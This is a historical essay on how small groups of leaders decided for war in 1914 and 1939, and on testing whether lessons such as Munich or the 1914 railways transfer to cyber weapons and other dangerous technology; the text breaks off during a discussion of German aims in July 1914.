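# Decision-making failures before the two world wars and their lessons for governing dangerous technology

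## The crises of 1914 and 1939 and who made the decisions

The First World War grew out of a diplomatic crisis in the summer of 1914, and the Second began when Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Both times, small groups in a handful of European capitals made the decisions that led to war. Political scientists have used those decisions ever since to test ideas about why states fight, and writers on governing dangerous technology, lately mainly artificial intelligence, draw warnings from them. As a crude measure of the wars' toll, *Decisions for War, 1914–1917* (Hamilton and Herwig, 2004) puts battle deaths among the great powers at about 16,000 per million Europeans in the Napoleonic Wars, 58,000 in the First World War and 94,000 in the Second.

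### Europe before the crisis of 1914

Six European states counted as great powers in 1914: Austria-Hungary, France, Germany, Great Britain, Italy and Russia. Most belonged to alliances, which are treaties in which states promise one another military help, usually under stated conditions. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance. France and Russia had their own alliance, and Britain had settled its disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907 without promising to fight for either. This looser group of three was called the Triple Entente.

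Under its treaty with Austria-Hungary, Germany had to help only if one of the Entente powers attacked without provocation, so an Austrian attack on Serbia did not oblige Germany to act. Italy's leaders read their own obligations the same way and stayed neutral. Hamilton and Herwig conclude that no treaty compelled any of the great powers to go to war in the summer of 1914.

In peacetime, most of the men in a continental army were reservists, living at home after a few years' service. Mobilisation meant calling them up and moving the armies by rail to their positions for war. A partial mobilisation drew on some military districts and a general mobilisation on all of them. Each army had a general staff, whose officers spent peacetime writing war plans and railway timetables. In wartime its chief usually ran operations, even if someone else held the title of commander.

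The 1914 crisis grew out of a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and its small neighbour Serbia. Austria-Hungary was a monarchy of two states and many peoples, including several million South Slavs, and it had annexed Bosnia in 1908. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and its government hoped to bring in the Serbs who still lived under Austro-Hungarian rule.

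### The July Crisis

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo, the Bosnian capital. Another conspirator had thrown a bomb at the couple earlier that morning and missed. The organisers then changed the route, apparently without telling the driver of the leading car, who took the old turning. The archduke's car stopped in front of Princip while the cars were reversing. Historians call the weeks from that day to Britain's entry into the war on 4 August the July Crisis.

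The weapons came from a Serbian state arsenal. Members of the Black Hand, a secret society of Serbian officers, had helped the conspirators smuggle them into Bosnia, and one of the society's leaders, Dragutin Dimitrijević, ran Serbian military intelligence. The Serbian government had not approved the plot. But the historian Annika Mombauer holds that it knew something beforehand and failed to stop it (*July Crisis 1914*, in the online encyclopedia of the war 1914-1918-online). Officials in Vienna blamed Serbia at once, though they could prove very little of this.

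Some Austro-Hungarian leaders had wanted a war with Serbia for years. General Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, chief of the general staff, demanded mobilisation the day after Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife were murdered. The foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold, agreed that it was a good time to settle with Serbia, but he first needed to know what Germany would do, since Russia might come to Serbia's aid.

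On 5 July, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador gave Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany a letter from Emperor Franz Joseph, which Count Alexander von Hoyos had brought to Berlin. Wilhelm at first declined to commit himself, because he saw a risk of serious complications in Europe and wanted to speak to his chancellor. After lunch he promised full support, even if war broke out between Austria-Hungary and Russia. *The "Blank Check"* (Szögyény-Marich, 1914), the ambassador's telegram home, reports that Wilhelm also said he would regret it if Vienna missed such a favourable moment. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, confirmed the promise on 6 July. It became known as the "blank cheque" because Germany set no limit on what its ally might do with it.

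On 7 July the Austro-Hungarian ministers met and decided to send Serbia an ultimatum. All except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, wanted demands so severe that Serbia would almost certainly refuse. They then held the document back for two weeks, partly because many soldiers were on leave for the harvest and partly because the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was about to visit Russia. Berchtold told Franz Joseph on 14 July that an ultimatum during the visit would make a joint French and Russian war more likely. Mombauer gives this calculation considerable weight. In the same encyclopedia, 1914-1918-online's *Civilian and Military Power* (2015) treats the visit's importance to the timing as an old exaggeration, which is hard to reconcile with what Berchtold told Franz Joseph.

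The Austro-Hungarian envoy in Belgrade, Baron Wladimir Giesl, delivered the ultimatum at six in the evening on 23 July. The Serbian prime minister was away campaigning, so the finance minister received it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Serbia had forty-eight hours to reply. *Austrian Ultimatum to Serbia, 23 July 1914* contains ten demands. Several concerned newspapers, schoolbooks and societies hostile to Austria-Hungary, and one required Serbia to dismiss officers whom Vienna would name later. The fifth and sixth went furthest, requiring Serbia to let Austro-Hungarian representatives help suppress the movement against the monarchy on Serbian soil and take part in the investigation of the plot. Giesl had instructions to break off relations however the Serbs replied.

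Serbia's reply of 25 July accepted most of Austria-Hungary's demands, some with reservations. It refused to let foreign officials join the judicial inquiry, saying this would violate its constitution, and offered to submit the dispute to the international tribunal at The Hague or to the great powers. An honest inquiry would also have led to Dimitrijević. Giesl left Belgrade that evening. When Wilhelm II read the reply, he thought every reason for war had gone. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed a conference, but Germany gave the idea only lukewarm support and Austria-Hungary did not take it up. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July and shelled Belgrade the next day.

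Russia's ministers met on 24 July. They advised Serbia not to resist an invasion, asked Vienna for more time, and sought the tsar's permission to mobilise part of the army if necessary. On 26 July Russia began what its regulations called the "period preparatory to war", a set of measures preceding mobilisation. Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilisation on 29 July but cancelled the order that evening. His ministers and generals protested, and on 30 July he gave way. The mobilisation took effect on 31 July.

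Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. On 4 August its troops marched into Belgium, whose neutrality the powers had promised in an 1839 treaty to respect and defend. Britain demanded that Germany stop, received no answer, and declared war that day. Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel with Serbia had started the crisis, did not declare war on Russia until 6 August.

### Who could take a country to war in 1914

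Hamilton and Herwig estimate that five, eight or perhaps ten people made the decision in each of the five powers that went to war. Bankers, industrialists, churchmen and newspaper owners took no part, and might have argued for a different course if they had. The law on declaring war differed from country to country.

| Government | Legal power to declare war | Leading civilians | Control of the armed forces |
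|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | Emperor Franz Joseph, on the advice of the Common Ministerial Council | Berchtold (foreign minister), Tisza (Hungarian prime minister) | Archduke Friedrich in name, Conrad in practice |
| Germany | Kaiser Wilhelm II, with the signature of the chancellor and the consent of the Bundesrat, the federal council | Bethmann Hollweg (chancellor), Gottlieb von Jagow (foreign secretary) | The Kaiser as supreme commander; Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, in his name |
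| Russia | Tsar Nicholas II | Sergei Sazonov (foreign minister) | The tsar, through General Vladimir Sukhomlinov (war minister) and the general staff |
| France | Premier, cabinet and Chamber of Deputies | Poincaré (president), René Viviani (premier) | The cabinet; General Joseph Joffre commanded the army |
| Great Britain | The cabinet, with the king's consent | Herbert Asquith (prime minister), Grey (foreign secretary) | Civilian ministers: Asquith himself for the army, Winston Churchill for the navy |

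In practice, the law was applied loosely. Franz Joseph, who was eighty-three, attended no ministerial councils in the weeks after the murders. He set two conditions, German support and Hungarian approval, and signed the papers once he had both. According to Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, he was physically unable to command the army, so the post went to Archduke Friedrich, who was to lend his authority and leave the running of operations to Conrad.

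A particular weakness in Germany was that only the Kaiser had authority over both civilian and military policy. The chancellor directed domestic and foreign policy but had almost no say over the army, and the chief of the general staff ran the army but had no authority to make foreign policy. 1914-1918-online's *Civilian and Military Power (Germany)* (2020) points out that the empire had no defence committee where civilians and soldiers could settle their differences, so coordination was left to the Kaiser. Moltke, the chief of the general staff, took on civilian responsibilities more than once. He wrote the ultimatum to Belgium, which was a job for the chancellor or the Foreign Office. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, had no vote on war itself but could refuse to fund it. On 4 August 1914 it approved five billion marks, with the support of the Social Democrats, who had always voted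 against military spending before.

In Russia the ministers agreed on a course and the tsar confirmed it. Sazonov argued hardest for mobilisation, the army and navy ministers assured their colleagues that Russia was strong enough to fight, and only the finance minister hesitated. In practice, though not in law, Poincaré and Viviani made most of France's decisions, but they were at sea or abroad until 29 July. After they returned, Poincaré had French troops withdraw ten kilometres from the frontier so that nobody could accuse France of starting the fighting.

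In 1914, Britain's cabinet had about twenty members, and a majority had to agree before the country could fight. For most of the crisis, no majority supported war, but the invasion of Belgium created one. The House of Commons never voted on the declaration of war.

In Vienna the civilians, apart from Tisza, hardly needed persuading, and in Paris and London civilians made the decisions themselves, so it was not the case everywhere that soldiers pushed aside reluctant civilians. The two monarchs with the clearest legal power to stop the move to war, Nicholas and Wilhelm, each said no at some point in the last days, until the men around them persuaded them to change their minds. Hamilton and Herwig take this as a sign of how much depended on chance and temperament when so few people were deciding.

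### From Munich to the invasion of Poland

The crisis of 1939 developed more slowly than that of 1914. Adolf Hitler had ruled Germany since 1933 and had annexed Austria in March 1938. That summer he demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border districts of Czechoslovakia. At Munich, on 29 and 30 September 1938, the leaders of Britain, France and Italy agreed to let him have it. No Czechoslovak minister took part in the talks. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, came home and announced "peace for our time". Munich is the standard example of appeasement, the policy of making concessions to a dissatisfied power to avoid war.

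On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Germany made the Czech lands a "protectorate", and Slovakia became a separate state under German influence. Hitler had told the world he did not want territory whose people were mostly not German, and he had now taken some. *What's the context?* (2019), by the British Foreign Office's historians, describes Chamberlain's first response as more sorrowful than angry. Public opinion had shifted further than his own views had. Throughout the second half of March, London received reports and rumours that Germany might move next against Poland, Romania or the Netherlands.

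On 31 March 1939, Chamberlain told the House of Commons that the government had no official confirmation of any planned attack on Poland, but he committed Britain to help if one came. *The British guarantee to Poland* (2009) reproduces his statement, which promised that the British government would at once give Poland "all support in their power" if two conditions were met: an action clearly threatened Polish independence, and the Polish government considered it vital to resist with its national forces. The second condition gave ministers in Warsaw part of the decision on whether Britain went to war.

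France endorsed the pledge, which Britain made in large part because France was willing to fight for Poland. The Chiefs of Staff, the professional heads of Britain's army, navy and air force, had advised Chamberlain that if Britain had to fight Germany, it should do so alongside Poland and France. The pledge was a stopgap while talks with other governments went on. Britain and Poland turned it into a mutual promise on 6 April and into a full treaty on 25 August.

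On 23 August 1939 the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, signed a non-aggression pact in Moscow with his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov. Each side promised not to attack the other or to help anyone who did. A secret protocol divided eastern Europe, including Poland, into German and Soviet spheres of influence. Hitler had planned to attack Poland on 26 August, but he postponed the attack on the evening of the 25th, after news of the Anglo-Polish treaty and word from Italy that it was not ready to fight.

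The postponement lasted less than a week, and Germany invaded Poland on 1 September. Britain and France demanded a withdrawal. At 11:15 a.m. on 3 September, Chamberlain announced on the radio that Britain was at war, and France declared war that afternoon. Soviet troops entered Poland from the east on 17 September.

### Who could take a country to war in 1939

Hitler was head of state and head of government. In February 1938 he removed the war minister and the commander of the army and took direct command of the armed forces. The cabinet did not meet again after that month. Generals such as Walther von Brauchitsch, the army's new commander, and Franz Halder, the chief of its general staff, planned the campaign he ordered, and Ribbentrop advised him on foreign policy. In 1914 the Kaiser had needed the chancellor's signature and the Bundesrat's consent to declare war, but by 1939 no person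 or institution in Germany had a comparable right to refuse.

Power in the Soviet Union was about as concentrated. Joseph Stalin held no government post that gave him the right to make treaties or go to war, but he controlled the Communist Party. Through it he controlled the Red Army and Molotov, who was both head of government and foreign minister.

In Britain, the cabinet still made the decisions. Chamberlain dominated it, with Lord Halifax as foreign secretary, and the Chiefs of Staff gave ministers a kind of joint advice that the German government had not received in 1914. Parliament had more influence than its formal powers suggest. When Chamberlain spoke to the Commons on 2 September without announcing a deadline for Germany, members of his own party were openly angry, and that night his ministers insisted on an ultimatum for the next morning.

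In France the premier, Édouard Daladier, was also minister of defence and of war, and General Maurice Gamelin was his chief military adviser. The French parliament voted money for the war on 2 September, and the government took that vote as its authority to declare war. In Poland, the foreign minister, Józef Beck, and the army's commander, Marshal Edward Śmigły-Rydz, made the main decisions.

### A century of argument about 1914

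In the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, the victors assigned responsibility for the First World War to Germany and its allies. Germans of nearly every party rejected this, and some writers in other countries doubted it too. *Guilt or Responsibility?*, Mombauer's 2015 review of the debate, describes how a more comfortable view had prevailed by the 1930s: nobody had really wanted the war, and impersonal forces such as alliances, arms races and nationalism had carried everyone into it. David Lloyd George, a member of the British cabinet in 1914 and later prime minister, wrote that Europe had "slithered over the brink".

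Fritz Fischer, a historian in Hamburg, broke that consensus in 1961 with *Griff nach der Weltmacht* ("Grab for World Power"). He argued that Germany's leaders had pursued world power since the 1890s and had deliberately unleashed the war to get it. Colleagues, several of whom had fought in the war, accused him of discrediting his own country. After some twenty years of debate, few historians accepted that Germany had planned the war long in advance, but most agreed that it bore a larger share of the responsibility than the other powers. Research on Vienna implicated Austria-Hungary as well.

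In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark refused to look for a guilty party. He examined Serbia, Russia and France much more closely than earlier historians usually had, and found leaders in every capital who would risk a war if the circumstances suited them. The book sold about 200,000 copies in Germany within months of its translation. In a German poll of January 2014, 19 per cent of respondents held their country mainly responsible for the war, while 58 per cent blamed all the participants.

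Clark's critics, including Mombauer, replied that the book passed over much of the evidence against Berlin. The sequence of events supports at least part of this complaint. Austria and Germany made almost all the important decisions in the first three and a half weeks of the July Crisis, and the other governments were reacting to an ultimatum that Austria meant Serbia to reject. Historians still disagree about how deliberate Germany's part was. In Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion among four scholars, John Röhl described a carefully laid German plan that rested on a disastrous miscalculation, and Thomas Otte replied that the Germans miscalculated because they had no plan.

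The two camps agree on more than their heated dispute suggests. Hardly any historian now thinks the war was inevitable, or that alliances and arms races caused it without anyone making a choice. Few think the leaders of 1914 did not know what they were doing, although the title of Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* may imply it. The leaders knew that a European war was possible and went ahead, but none of them intended one so long or so large.

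Historians agree much more about 1939 than about 1914. They generally accept that Hitler wanted a war of conquest in eastern Europe and attacked Poland on purpose. The best-known dissenter, A. J. P. Taylor, published *The Origins of the Second World War* in the same year as Fischer's book. He presented Hitler as an opportunist who blundered into a general war, but persuaded few specialists. Historians still dispute whether Hitler expected Britain and France to fight for Poland, and whether an earlier or firmer threat would have deterred him.

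## What it takes for a lesson of history to apply again

A lesson of history is an argument with three premises: some feature of the earlier situation helped cause the failure, the same feature is present now, and changing it would have led to a better result. Politicians often talk as if Munich had settled how to deal with aggressive dictators, but that popular lesson holds only if a firmer threat would have stopped Hitler.

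### The transfer test

Put as questions, the premises make a test of whether a lesson transfers from one situation to another.

1. *Was this a cause then?* Without it, the failure should have been less likely.
2. *Is the same arrangement present now?* It must be able to do the same kind of damage, even if it looks different or has a new name.
3. *Would the remedy have changed the outcome?* Removing one cause may achieve little if the others were strong enough without it.

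A "no" to any of these defeats the lesson, though the advice may still be good for some other reason.

The archduke's driver in Sarajevo took the old turning because the organisers had not told him about the new route. If they had, Princip would probably not have had his shot, so the mix-up was a cause of the assassination. Avoiding it might not have kept the peace for long, since Conrad had wanted a war with Serbia for years and could have found another occasion. Today the specific lesson is useful to people who plan motorcades and to hardly anyone else. Reworded as "tell people when the plan changes", it applies almost everywhere, but nobody needs the history of 1914 to believe it. Many supposed lessons of the world wars have this problem, because wording them more generally makes them easier to apply elsewhere but also makes them depend less on what happened in the wars.

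The question about the remedy is usually the hardest to answer because the remedy was never tried. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Myth of the Munich Analogy* argued in 1972 that because nobody took a firm stand against Hitler in 1938, the belief that firmness would have stopped him is speculation. Britain did promise to fight for Poland in 1939, and Hitler attacked anyway. But by then he had seen Britain and France give way once, so the failure of 1939 doesn't show what a threat would have done a year earlier.

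Doubts about the premises also compound. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 51 per cent sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), and people who cite Munich rarely express that much doubt.

Slogans and forecasts resemble lessons from history but are less useful. The slogan "No more Munichs" gives a conclusion without the premises, so a listener has nothing to check. A forecast has premises, but they differ from those of a lesson. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) sets out the usual reasoning: a past situation led to a certain outcome, today's situation is similar, and therefore a similar outcome will follow. A lesson requires only that some arrangement raises the risk of war and that people can change it, so it can be sound even if war is very unlikely today.

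Some resemblances are also loose. American Heritage's *The 1914 Analogy*, an essay from the 1980s, listed nineteen similarities between Europe in 1914 and the Cold War, including price shocks, interlocking alliances, terrorism, unreliable client states and leaders of uncertain quality. It also named one essential difference, that the major powers no longer wanted a major war. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a major war. The essay never identified which of the nineteen features had helped cause the First World War, and if the one difference was what mattered, the number of similarities was irrelevant.

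### The method of Neustadt and May

Much of the practical advice on using history comes from *Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard. May had found in earlier research that policymakers tended to seize on the first comparison that came to mind without checking whether it fitted. Neustadt and May expected policymakers to keep making comparisons anyway. The historian Francis Gavin recalls in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017) that the two likened the problem to sex education, because teenagers will have sex whatever anyone says, so one may as well help them do it more safely.

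*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes how the method works. Before discussing what to do, officials list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody brings up a historical parallel, they also list the similarities and differences between the two situations. May's rule of thumb was to keep talking until there were at least three of each. Neustadt and May wanted to slow what they called the "plunge toward action", in which officials decide what to do before anyone has asked how the problem arose.

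The book contains nearly a dozen such techniques. Officials draw a timeline of the issue, going back as far as they can, and ask who, what, where, when and why, as a journalist would. They put odds on the results they expect. They look up what the other side's leaders have lived through, to improve on the stereotypes they started with. They also ask what new evidence would make them give up a presumption, which the book calls "Alexander's question".

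A dispute from 2025 shows how the lists can help. When Donald Trump proposed that Ukraine give up territory in exchange for peace with Russia, opponents cited Munich. ASPI Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) accepts that they might be right, but notes that Ukraine in 2025 and Czechoslovakia in 1938 were alike in some ways and different in many others. For example, Russia has nuclear weapons and Nazi Germany did not. Anyone who draws the parallel is claiming that this difference does not matter, which may be defensible but is much harder to defend than the remark that Ukraine looks like another Munich.

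The lists do not show which entries matter. Three likenesses are easy to find when an essayist can find nineteen. A careful official could fill both columns and still choose the wrong parallel, because he or she has not asked whether any shared feature caused the earlier failure. The lists help people notice features they would otherwise overlook, and the transfer test is a way to check whether each feature did harm and whether changing it would have helped.

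### Railways in 1914 and cyber weapons today

Gavin made a full comparison of this kind for a book of fourteen historical analogies for cyber conflict. Cyber weapons are programs and techniques for spying on, disrupting or damaging an opponent's computers and the machines they control. He compared them with the railways that carried Europe's armies to war. According to a long-standing explanation of the 1914 crisis, railways made it more dangerous because they gave an advantage to the side that mobilised first, so each general staff feared falling behind and the diplomats ran out of time.

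Gavin found four similarities between railways and cyber technology. Neither does most of the fighting. Trains mattered in war because they delivered soldiers and guns, and a cyber attack cannot invade or occupy a country, though it can help an army that does. Both also began as civilian technologies that made societies much richer, so it can be hard to tell peaceful from military uses, and clumsy restrictions could do more harm than good.

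Railways and computer networks have also drawn countries closer together. Optimists in each period expected this to make war less likely, but in 1914 it did not. Finally, both let countries act faster over long distances. Building a railway or preparing a cyber attack can take years, but once a conflict begins, events move faster than leaders are used to.

The differences were at least as large.

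| | Railways in 1914 | Cyber weapons, according to Gavin |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Tracks and trains stood in the open, and foreign intelligence services could measure them | Software and skilled people matter most, and outsiders can hardly measure either before an attack |
| Attribution | Everyone could see where a troop train came from and where it was going | Attackers can hide where an attack came from, perhaps permanently |
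| Flexibility | Planners could not quickly change the routes or capacity, or easily alter a movement once it had begun | Operators can adjust an attack as it goes on and switch between civilian and military uses unnoticed |
| State ownership | Railways were an expression of state power | Groups other than states can also acquire and use them |

Gavin called the analogy "at best, an imperfect fit". He noted that the consulting firm Booz Allen had looked for precedents for cyber attacks in disease outbreaks, food safety, wildfires, nuclear non-proliferation and the response to the 2004 tsunami, and had left out the July Crisis.

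His larger objection was that railways did not cause the First World War. German ambitions, French resentment over the lost provinces of Alsace and Lorraine, Austrian fear of Serbian nationalism and Russian designs on the declining Ottoman Empire had, he argued, set the powers against one another. New military technology at most encouraged leaders to gamble, because it helped persuade them that a war would be short and decisive. He wanted governments to study their rivals' politics before the effects of a technology.

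This correction is useful, but it does not fully explain 1914 either. By Gavin's own account, the same rivalries had produced dangerous crises in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912–13, and none led to a war between the great powers. Europe had its railways in all those years too, so neither the rivalries nor the railways alone can explain why diplomacy failed in 1914 after working before. The difference must be partly due to what particular people decided that July.

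The railway lesson's account of the cause might pass the transfer test, but the case is weak. Cyber weapons also create time pressure, but without the visible race to mobilise. The obvious remedy, doing without railways, was never available. Gavin instead suggests better institutions for consultation between and within governments, but that is a separate lesson and needs its own evidence.

Concluding that cyber weapons are safe because they differ from railways would be as bad a mistake as accepting the comparison whole. Gavin worried about three of their properties in a crisis: nobody can be sure who attacked or how strong an opponent is, events may move faster than leaders can decide, and attacks can change form and keep a government from seeing what is happening. Only the speed has a close parallel in the railways. The other two dangers come from ways in which cyber weapons are unlike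 trains. In 1914 the general staffs could at least count one another's railway lines.

### Munich in Korea, Suez and Vietnam

Leaders seldom work through a comparison this carefully. On 19 July 1950, a few weeks after North Korea invaded the South, President Harry Truman asked Congress to support sending American troops. He said that the free nations had learned "the fateful lesson of the 1930's" and stated it directly: "Appeasement leads only to further aggression and ultimately to war." Ghilani and colleagues use the speech to show how a remark about the past becomes a prediction.

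Six years later the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, used the same precedent against Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian president, who had taken over the Suez Canal. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) quotes Eden's letter to President Dwight Eisenhower. Eden wrote that Hitler had built up his position through a series of planned moves, and that the seizure of the canal was the "opening gambit" in Nasser's campaign to drive Western influence out of the Arab world. He answered the objection that one should wait until Nasser's intentions were clear by saying that this argument had prevailed in 1936.

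Eden had been foreign secretary for part of the 1930s, but that experience did not make the comparison a good one. In Neustadt and May's terms, he *knew* that Nasser had taken the canal and *presumed* that a campaign of conquest would follow. Even if concessions had helped Hitler, they were so dangerous because Germany was strong. Egypt was far weaker than Britain or France, so the comparison lacked the feature that mattered most. Eisenhower was not persuaded, and American pressure forced Britain to withdraw.

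President Lyndon Johnson also publicly invoked Munich as a reason not to compromise in Vietnam. South Korea survived its war, Suez humiliated Britain, and the United States eventually lost in Vietnam. Because leaders invoked Munich before such different results, the precedent is a poor guide on its own.

The precedent may not have driven any of these decisions, since a leader may decide first and look for a historical excuse afterwards. Khong (1992) examined this problem in *Analogies at War*, a study of the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965. He argued that leaders use analogies not only to persuade others but also to judge what kind of situation they face and what their options are likely to lead to. Besides Munich, he examined the Korean War and Dien Bien Phu, the battle in which Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. Munich was an argument for firmness, while Dien Bien Phu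 was a warning that a Western army could lose in Vietnam.

Mumford thinks people have since come to use historical comparisons more as excuses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, supporters of invading Iraq compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, while opponents invoked Vietnam, each side picking the history that suited its politics. Yet some of Mumford's own evidence supports Khong. At a closed meeting the day after the attacks, President George W. Bush complained that his advisers were thinking of the 1991 Gulf War. He considered that the wrong analogy and had Vietnam in mind instead. He was not addressing the public, so the comparison probably had some influence on his own thinking.

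Persuading the public is still a good reason to cite history. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. When a fictional president justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than when he used no analogy. Analogies worked better than appeals to gut feeling but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. A bad analogy can also win support, and governments on opposite sides of a war can use the same one. Vladimir Putin has cited the appeasement of the 1930s to justify attacking Ukraine, while critics of concessions to him cite it as a reason to resist.

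### What irrelevant details do to judgement

Thomas Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, tested whether a comparison can sway people when it has no bearing on the decision. In his first two studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college coaches rated hypothetical American football players. Players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position received higher ratings.

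In the last study, 42 political science students read about an imaginary international crisis and recommended what the United States should do. Gilovich included incidental details meant to remind them of either the events leading to the Second World War or Vietnam. The details had no bearing on the merits of intervening, but they changed the recommendations, even among students who did not consider the crisis similar to the historical events. This is a problem for Neustadt and May, whose lists can only address comparisons that someone has mentioned aloud.

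Samples of 14, 18 and 42 are too small to show how large the effect is. Ghilani and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,282 people, three of them preregistered. They asked about real events, which should make the results more relevant to politics. The first study had 132 participants, mostly Belgian students, and the second had 392 British adults. Participants in both read a short text about the origins of the Second World War. Some read that the Allies had been too harsh on Germany at Versailles in 1919, and others that Britain and France had been too soft at Munich in 1938. Everyone then read an invented news article that presented American policy towards Iran's nuclear programme as either tough or conciliatory, and predicted what Iran would do.

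If people apply such lessons, participants who had read about Versailles should have expected toughness to backfire, and those who had read about Munich should have expected conciliation to backfire. Only participants who knew little about the Iranian negotiations tended to follow this pattern. The effect was clearer in a third study, with 361 people. Participants read either that American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had led to the attacks of 2001 or that the strikes had prevented something worse. The first group expected more harm from an Italian intervention against the Islamic State. A fourth study, with 397 participants, compared Catalonia with Kosovo and found no effect.

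Across all four studies, the average effect was a tiny 0.08 of a standard deviation and was not statistically significant. Among people who knew less than average about the current situation, it was 0.24, which is still small but statistically significant. So a single reminder of Munich probably does not change most people's expectations much. The results are more worrying for new technologies, because few officials know enough about the present situation to counter a vivid story about the past. But the participants were mostly students and members of the public, and nobody has shown that a cabinet in a crisis would react the same way.

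The experiments with Versailles and Munich also illustrate that a historical event alone is little guide to policy. The two texts offered explanations of the same war but opposite advice. To choose between them, a reader has to work out what caused the war, which can't be learned from similarities between Iran and Germany, however close they are.

### Kennedy and *The Guns of August*

The best-known successful use of a historical lesson came in October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* a few months earlier, and its account of how Europe's governments blundered into war in 1914 made a strong impression on him. According to Donato, Kennedy was determined that no future historian would write a similar book about his own administration.

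Neustadt and May generally admired how Kennedy and his advisers used history during the Cuban missile crisis. The group used few analogies and examined those it used. The proposed surprise air strike on Cuba reminded some of them of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and this moral comparison helped turn Kennedy against an immediate strike. They dropped parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 as less useful. Kennedy consulted widely, changed his mind when new information arrived, and tried to see the crisis as Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did. He chose a naval blockade, and the two leaders reached a settlement without going to war.

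The outcome of the Cuban missile crisis does not show that Tuchman was right about 1914. Slowing down and leaving an opponent a way out are sensible in almost any confrontation between nuclear powers, whether or not the governments of 1914 failed to do so. Kennedy and Khrushchev also both knew that a nuclear war could destroy their countries within days, a reason for restraint that no leader had in July 1914. Donato, who thinks that history played a pivotal part in the decisions, accepts that giving it the credit for ending the crisis would be simplistic.

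Neither the failure at Suez nor the survival of South Korea settles whether firmness would have worked against Hitler in 1938. The outcome of applying a lesson is evidence about the lesson's advice, but only weak evidence when there is one case with many other causes. Checking whether the lesson describes the original event correctly requires the records of 1914 or 1938.

On that question, historians have moved away from the story that impressed Kennedy. Gavin complains that political scientists still base theories on accounts of the July Crisis that historians have long contested, including the idea of an accidental war and much of Fischer's alternative. Fischer's book had appeared in German the year before the missile crisis. If Kennedy had read it instead of Tuchman, he might have concluded that one government had wanted war in 1914 and that the others should have confronted it sooner.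 In October 1962, that would have been an argument for the air strike.

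## Miscalculation and knowingly accepted risk

Better information might have stopped the governments of 1914 if they blundered into war, as Tuchman thought, but a warning would have been little use if one of them wanted the war, as Fischer thought. Any lesson about information therefore depends on what the leaders of 1914 and 1939 expected to happen and how much they minded.

A miscalculation is a decision based on a false estimate of what others will do or what losses a war will bring. An accepted risk is a danger that a decision-maker estimates roughly correctly and accepts anyway. The two can look identical from the outside, because in both cases the leader acts, war follows, and he says afterwards that he never wanted it.

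### Error, accident and gamble

Suppose a leader attacks a small country that a great power protects. He may wrongly expect the protector to stand aside, which is a miscalculation about its resolve. He may expect the protector to fight but wrongly expect a short war with few losses, which is a miscalculation about how bad the war will be. Or he may judge both correctly and knowingly accept the risk because he thinks the prize is worth it. In an accidental war, nobody with the authority to start a war decides to start one. For example, a frontier patrol fires by mistake, and the shooting spreads before either government can stop it.

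Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. A leader values a local victory at 10, a general war at −50 and doing nothing at 0. If *p* is the chance that his attack leads to general war, the attack is worth on average

10 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* = 10 − 60*p*

This is above zero only when *p* is below 1 in 6. If he values general war at −5, the sum becomes 10 − 15*p*, and the attack is worthwhile when *p* is below 2 in 3. A leader who prefers general war to a local victory, and values it at 12, will attack whatever the value of *p*.

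| Value the leader puts on general war | Attack pays when the chance of general war is | Average value if the chance is 10% | Average value if the chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | below 1 in 6 | 4 | −14 |
| −5 | below 2 in 3 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 12 | anything at all | 10.2 | 10.8 |

If all three leaders believe the chance of general war is 10 per cent, all three attack. If an adviser then convinces them that the true chance is 40 per cent, only the leader who dreads general war changes his mind. The leader who values general war at −5 still expects to gain from attacking, even though he now knows the true chance. To stop him, someone would have to raise the chance above 2 in 3 or make him care more about general war.

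The real cases add two complications. A leader may put general war at −5 because he wrongly thinks it will be short. A better estimate of how bad the war would be could then stop him, even though a better estimate of its likelihood would not. A leader may also think that doing nothing will leave his country worse off. If he puts waiting at −20, he will attack at any chance of general war below 1 in 2, even if he puts general war at −50.

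### What Germany wanted in July 1914

German officials spoke of "localising" the conflict, meaning that Austria-Hungary would crush Serbia while the other great powers stayed out. If they really expected this, they misjudged Russia's resolve. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) contains a long debate over the evidence, in which the historian Marc Trachtenberg attacks Fischer's use of documents and the political scientist Dale Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker reply.

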